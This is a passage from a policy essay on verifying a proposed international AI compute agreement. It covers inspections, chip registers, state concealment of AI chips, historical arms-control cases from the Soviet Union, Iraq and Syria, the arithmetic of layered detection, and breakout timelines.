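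The accuser may ask to send an observer, but the host can refuse, and the final report then records the refusal. Hosts have reason to be wary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for American companies (2006) warns that the convention's confidentiality rules do not apply to observers.

New START shows how little inspectors may need to see. The host could cover a missile's warheads, and inspectors counted the covered objects without learning what they looked like underneath.

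Managed access should suit a suspected chip site quite well, because an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a breach whatever it has computed. Inspectors would need to see the hardware and identify the chips, but not read a disk or log in to a server, so the host could remove the drives and cut the network before the inspectors arrived. Finding out whether the chips had trained a forbidden model would require much deeper access, which the host could argue about separately.

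A cheating state could use covers and locked rooms to hide a small cluster more easily than a large one. Ten thousand H100s fill about 300 racks, at four servers per rack, and their cooling plant would be hard to explain. A hundred chips fill three or four racks. If those racks were in one of 50 sensitive rooms and inspectors could open ten at random, they would have a 20% chance of finding the chips. Inspectors could improve their odds by measuring the power and cooling supplied to each closed room, but the host might regard those figures as secret too.

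Article VII proposes more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners at declared sites with sensitive work. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could seem unfair. Both powers would probably claim the exemption for their military data centres, where a secret training project would be easiest to protect.

### A register is also a list of targets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict explains why states seldom limit their arms by agreement, even though arms races cost both sides a great deal. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure of compliance. But what it sees may also help it to attack. If *a* is the least transparency that would reassure the rival and *s* is the most that the host can allow without endangering itself, an agreement is possible only when

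a ≤ s

When the rival needs to see more than the host can safely show, both sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal they could trust. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the great powers' competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

The register in the MIRI draft would show the United States and China where every covered cluster is. Centralisation would also make the clusters easier to attack, because an attacker might need to hit only a few dozen buildings instead of finding and hitting thousands. The sites' transformers and cooling towers stand in the open. A country whose armed forces relied on AI models running at those sites could lose the use of those models on the first day of a war.

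Scher and colleagues see the same vulnerability as an advantage. They think a state is less likely to attempt a breakout if it expects others to disable its chips before it succeeds (deterrence by denial), and that others could shut down data centres without much collateral damage. Their argument depends on how long a training run takes. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about two months, which might be long enough for other states to discover and stop it. The same chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, too quickly for a strike to interrupt.

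The danger of handing over a register of data centres also depends on whether another state would attack them. An American attack on Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war. That risk could give Beijing some reassurance when it handed over its register, but it would also make Washington's threat to stop a Chinese breakout less believable. Other states could credibly threaten the data centres of a state without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, which gives that state a strong reason to keep some chips off the register.

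The register would reveal less about the largest sites than it might seem, since foreign intelligence services probably know of most of them already. It would reveal more about smaller sites and military ones. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way to reduce this exposure in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), using North Korea's nuclear sites as their example. A state would first hand over its complete list in encrypted form, then reveal the entries one group at a time. A mathematical check would show whether it had changed any entry since handing over the list.

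With chips, the United States and China could each unlock a few of the other's entries every month and send inspectors to those sites. If one of them found a cluster by other means, the other would have to unlock the matching entry or admit that it had not declared the cluster. Neither side would have a full list of targets until late in the process. The drawback is that clusters would go unmonitored until their entries were unlocked, and even 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks.

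## When a state organises the concealment itself

A company that hid AI chips would have to fool its own government as well as foreign inspectors. If the government hid them, the police would not look for them, the customs office could report whatever figures ministers wanted, and a technician who told the truth might go to prison. Scher and colleagues say the two main threats to the agreement are secret projects run by member states and countries that never join. They admit it is hard to predict how well verification would stop either.

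They think large secret state data centres probably do not exist yet, and they want intelligence services to map other countries' clusters before an agreement takes effect. Evidence gathered before then should be more reliable, because governments have less reason to falsify it. But American export controls already give Chinese buyers a reason to hide their purchases.

### What a government can and cannot control

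The next table sorts the main kinds of evidence by who controls them. The last column gives a rough judgement of their value.

| Evidence | Who controls it | Value against a government that hides chips |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' reports and the national register | Host government | Low |
| Domestic sales, customs and electricity records | Host government | Low |
| National searches with foreign observers | Host government | Low |
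| Interviews inside the country | Host government, through pressure on witnesses | Low to moderate |
| Foreign suppliers' records | Foreign companies and governments | High for imported chips, very low for chips made at home |
| Satellite images | Foreign governments and companies | High for large undisguised sites, low for others |
| Informants, defectors and intercepted messages | Foreign intelligence services | Sometimes decisive, but unpredictable |
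| Challenge inspections | The host can refuse | High if the tip is right and the host complies |

The Chinese government cannot alter TSMC's ledgers or delete an American company's archive of satellite images. These records will offer less protection as Chinese factories make more of the country's chips. Chinese inspectors checking on the United States might not get access to TSMC's records in Taiwan, and might not trust them if they did.

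A secret project also needs people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to ban, so an intelligence service might notice if many of them disappeared from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. This clue would be weaker under the MIRI draft, because researchers who complied with the ban would also stop publishing on the banned topics.

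### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union shows how long a state can run a very large secret programme under a treaty that has no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, took effect in March 1975 with the Soviet Union among its founding members. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

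The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people, and estimates for the whole programme reach about 60,000.

Outsiders got one strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but experts disagreed for years. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet account plausible. He later led the team that traced the deaths to a plume from the plant, but the team could do its fieldwork only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it published its findings in 1994.

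In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information each year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, as a confidence-building measure. The Soviet reports presented the country's work as defensive or civilian. No inspector could check them, and a government that believed them would have been worse informed than one that had received no reports.

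The decisive evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia then promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological sites as well, but never opened the main ones. The US State Department has assessed in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme.

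This record is a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers. Suppose that only 1,000 of the tens of thousands of employees knew enough to expose the programme. One of them exposed it convincingly in about fourteen and a half years, a rate of about 0.007% per insider per year. At that rate, a chip project with 200 insiders would have a 1.4% chance of exposure each year. This estimate rests on a single case, and Soviet scientists could rarely travel. The asylum and legal protection in the MIRI draft should raise the chance, but nobody knows by how much.

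### Iraq's hidden programme and its missing weapons

Foreign governments missed most of Iraq's large nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and before 2003 the American and British governments were confident that Iraq had weapons that no longer existed.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it in order. Some of Iraq's secret nuclear work went on in other buildings there, which routine inspections did not cover. When the United States began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

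The inspectors could do so because Iraq had lost a war, and the ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave them far wider access than an ordinary treaty would have. In June they photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to its enrichment work the next month. In September inspectors found documents on weapon design and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

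For four years, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. UN inspectors undermined the denial largely with evidence from foreign suppliers, which showed that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with them, and handed over a large archive. The supplier evidence is an encouraging precedent for tracing chips through foreign sellers, because the Iraqi government could not alter its suppliers' records.

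People later drew wrong conclusions from the unexplained quantities. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991 with no inspectors present and had kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. In less than four months, the UN commission under Hans Blix carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles. Blix warned the Security Council against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he could not rule it out. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

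The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. A state that had scrapped its hidden chips without witnesses could end up in the same position.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria's case is closer to the chip problem, because Syria joined a treaty with inspectors, gave them a list and left things off it. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation destroyed them. OPCW's *Progress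 in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

The inspectors began to doubt Syria's declaration in 2014. Their discoveries had forced Syria to amend it 17 times by September 2021, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Of the 26 issues they had raised, they had resolved only seven by May 2026. The OPCW never certified the declaration as complete, so other governments knew that it might not be. But they didn't know where the weapons were, and Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

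Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW reported that more than 100 places might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. In June Syria declared another production facility, another chemical used to make nerve agents, and two storage sites where it was keeping the finds. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, gave these details to the Security Council in September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

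Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The American delegate told the Council that the munitions awaiting destruction were empty, so they reveal little about how much chemical agent Assad's government kept back.

The search has been slow even with a willing government. Inspectors visited just over 20 places between March 2025 and May 2026, with an interruption for security reasons. At that rate, 100 more would take almost six years. Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, blames landmines, damaged sites and records that Assad's government hid or destroyed, Arab News reports. Evidence has also disappeared since Assad fell. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo that the authorities had reported to the OPCW. Inspectors identified more suspected weapons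 equipment in early November 2026, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

Outsiders learned the full story of the Soviet, Iraqi and Syrian programmes only after a senior Soviet scientist defected, Iraq lost a war and the Syrian government fell. In these cases, suspicion usually came years before proof. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from them, because programmes that stayed secret are missing from the record.

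### Two assessments of layered verification

Because each method can fail, researchers propose combining several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "largely independent" layers and argues that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. The paper draws on published work and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

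| Layer | What it would examine | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's own record of its work | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors outside the chip | Power use and other physical signs, compared with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
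| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Already exists |

The three technical layers mostly monitor chips fitted with the equipment. They could make declared chips harder to remove or misuse, which would limit the supply for a secret site. But they would not reveal a data centre full of chips that inspectors had never seen. To find one, other states would depend mainly on the three layers that involve people, and the paper rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

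The paper is optimistic overall and outlines a plausible answer to every practical obstacle it identifies, including ways to counter a range of evasion tactics. But it warns that governments could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and it gives no date for that progress. Engineers would need to learn how to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and how to tell from network traffic whether a cluster did only the work its owner declared. They would also have to build tamper-proof enclosures and detect data designed to pass a check that repeats only part of a training run. The paper recommends public funding, pilot projects and attempts to break each system.

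The paper's list of research problems omits the three layers that rely on people, partly because the research was unclassified. The most important methods for finding a hidden site therefore have the least developed public research agenda. The paper also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out much shorter runs that would still break the MIRI draft's limit.

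The other main assessment is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford. They deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve fast, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may also have to cover.

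On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a jointly checked data centre to analyse the results without exposing secrets. Even then, rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify.

The four assumptions do not include a government having already hidden chips. The five-year estimate is mainly about showing what known data centres compute, not how long it would take to find unknown ones. Harack and colleagues expect a state's own satellites and intelligence to reveal the broad shape of another country's computing and power infrastructure, but that could easily miss a modest secret site.

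Agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be, because Miles Brundage contributed to both and Aaron Scher, who worked on the MIRI draft, contributed to the Oxford report. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 study deals more directly with hidden sites and reaches a less optimistic conclusion.

In Venice in September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for techniques that would let states check safety claims made by developers and perhaps by one another. The Chinese government has been more guarded in nuclear arms control. It has usually argued that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, partly because a smaller arsenal is safer if rivals can't locate it. If Beijing took the same view of chips, it would object to the register itself, and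 Washington could easily mistake that objection for a sign of cheating.

### Why independence matters so much

The case for layers rests on simple arithmetic. If five independent methods each detect cheating half the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Combining methods works only if they fail for unrelated reasons. A single secrecy programme that screens staff, restricts their travel and punishes their relatives would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together. If it defeated all three, the two remaining methods would have a combined 75% chance of detection. If it defeated four, the chance would fall to 50%.

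A weakness shared by several methods matters even when it defeats none of them completely. Suppose that a government's secrecy is equally likely to be tight or loose. Each method detects cheating 10% of the time when secrecy is tight and 90% when it is loose, or half the time on average. Together, five such methods detect a tightly guarded project 41% of the time and a loosely guarded one almost always, which averages about 70%. Five independent methods that each succeed half the time would reach 97%. Increasing the number of methods to ten would raise detection to only 83% with the shared weakness, compared with 99.9% if the methods were independent.

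A new method therefore helps more if it differs in kind from those already in use. If the state doing the checking already relies on several kinds of insider, a foreign chip maker's records should help it more than further interviews. But even physical evidence can share a weakness with human sources if the same officials plan the site and choose its staff.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent methods wrongly flags an honest state 5% of the time, at least one will do so 23% of the time. An agreement would need a way to check an alarm before anyone acted on it, because a mistaken accusation can do serious harm, as it did in Iraq.

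### What a clean result is worth

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that China is hiding chips, and an investigation finds nothing. If *s* is the chance of cheating before the investigation and *d* is the chance that the investigation would have exposed it, the chance of cheating afterwards is

s(1 − d) ÷ (s(1 − d) + 1 − s)

The formula assumes that an honest state always gets a clean result. If the chance of exposing cheating is 90%, the remaining suspicion is 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or about 1%. If the chance is 50%, the remaining suspicion is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5%. The table also includes observers who began with more suspicion.

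| Chance of exposing cheating | Suspicion starts at 10% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% | 94% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 90% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 66% |
| 97% | 0.3% | 3% | 36% |

The last column helps explain why inspections did not prevent the 2003 war. An official who was 95% sure that Iraq had forbidden weapons, and who accepted that inspectors were 90% likely to find them, could still think Iraq was probably guilty after the inspectors found nothing. Many officials also assumed that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they gave less weight to a clean result. Some suspicion between the United States and China would survive in the same way, however well the inspectors worked.

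The chance of exposing cheating is the hardest number to obtain. Five methods together have a 97% chance if they are independent, but only 70% in the example of shared secrecy. Finding nothing would therefore lower a 10% suspicion of cheating to 0.3% in the first case and 3% in the second. Governments could improve their estimates with exercises in which one friendly country sets up a small secret cluster and another tries to find it. The results would be a better guide than theory, though an ally would probably take fewer risks to guard the secret than a rival would.

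### Detection in time to respond

No method will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. American officials faced this decision when the Senate debated the INF Treaty in 1988. US agencies disagreed about how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had built, and critics feared that the Soviets would keep a secret reserve.

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, told senators that "effective verification" should mean that the United States could detect any militarily significant Soviet violation of the limits early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit. By that standard, a few hidden missiles were tolerable, because the Soviet Union already had many other nuclear weapons and crews could not test or practise with banned missiles without risking discovery.

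This distinction soon mattered in practice. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them without telling the Americans, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. American officials saw this as bad faith, but a few dozen short-range missiles did not change the military balance.

For chips, the standard amounts to an inequality:

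time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to finish the dangerous run

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 months on 10,000 hidden H100s. Governments that needed six months to decide and act would have 13 months to discover it. With 100,000 hidden chips, the run would take 58 days, and those governments would be too late to stop it even if they discovered it on the first day. In North Korea, 20 months passed between the IAEA's request for access in 1993 and the deal that froze plutonium production.

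Two of Nitze's reasons for accepting some risk don't carry over to AI. A hidden missile added little to a large arsenal, whereas a single trained model might pose the whole danger by itself. Missile crews also needed visible tests, but developers can test a model inside the building where they trained it. Effective verification is still the right standard, because perfect detection isn't available, but it permits much less risk for chips than it did for missiles.

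Detecting a violation in time also achieves little without an effective response. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Five years of diplomacy did not get Russia to give up the missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew and the treaty ended.

### Leaving openly

A state could also break the agreement without hiding anything. It could expel the inspectors, take over its declared data centres and begin training. Every other government would know at once, so a perfect detection system would add nothing.

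The stock of declared chips would determine how fast this breakout could go. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one run, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about three days, and one a hundred times larger would take nine and a half months. Engineers would first have to connect the sites and prepare the software and data. Still, other states might have only weeks to respond if a run near the 2025 frontier were enough to be dangerous.

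Under the MIRI draft, a departing state would give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would be expected to help reassure the other states during that year. If it left, the other states would treat it as having given up its right to AI infrastructure, and they could take Protective Actions if it pursued dangerous AI work. A government that intended to race ahead would have little reason to wait out the year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and kept its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

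The paper mentions stronger barriers that its draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep working. States could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

Each option would slow an open breakout, but would also give foreigners power over computers that a country's economy or armed forces might need in a crisis. A government that feared a rival might use that power would have more reason to hide chips as a reserve beyond the rival's reach. The switches and licences would also not affect older chips that the state had never declared.
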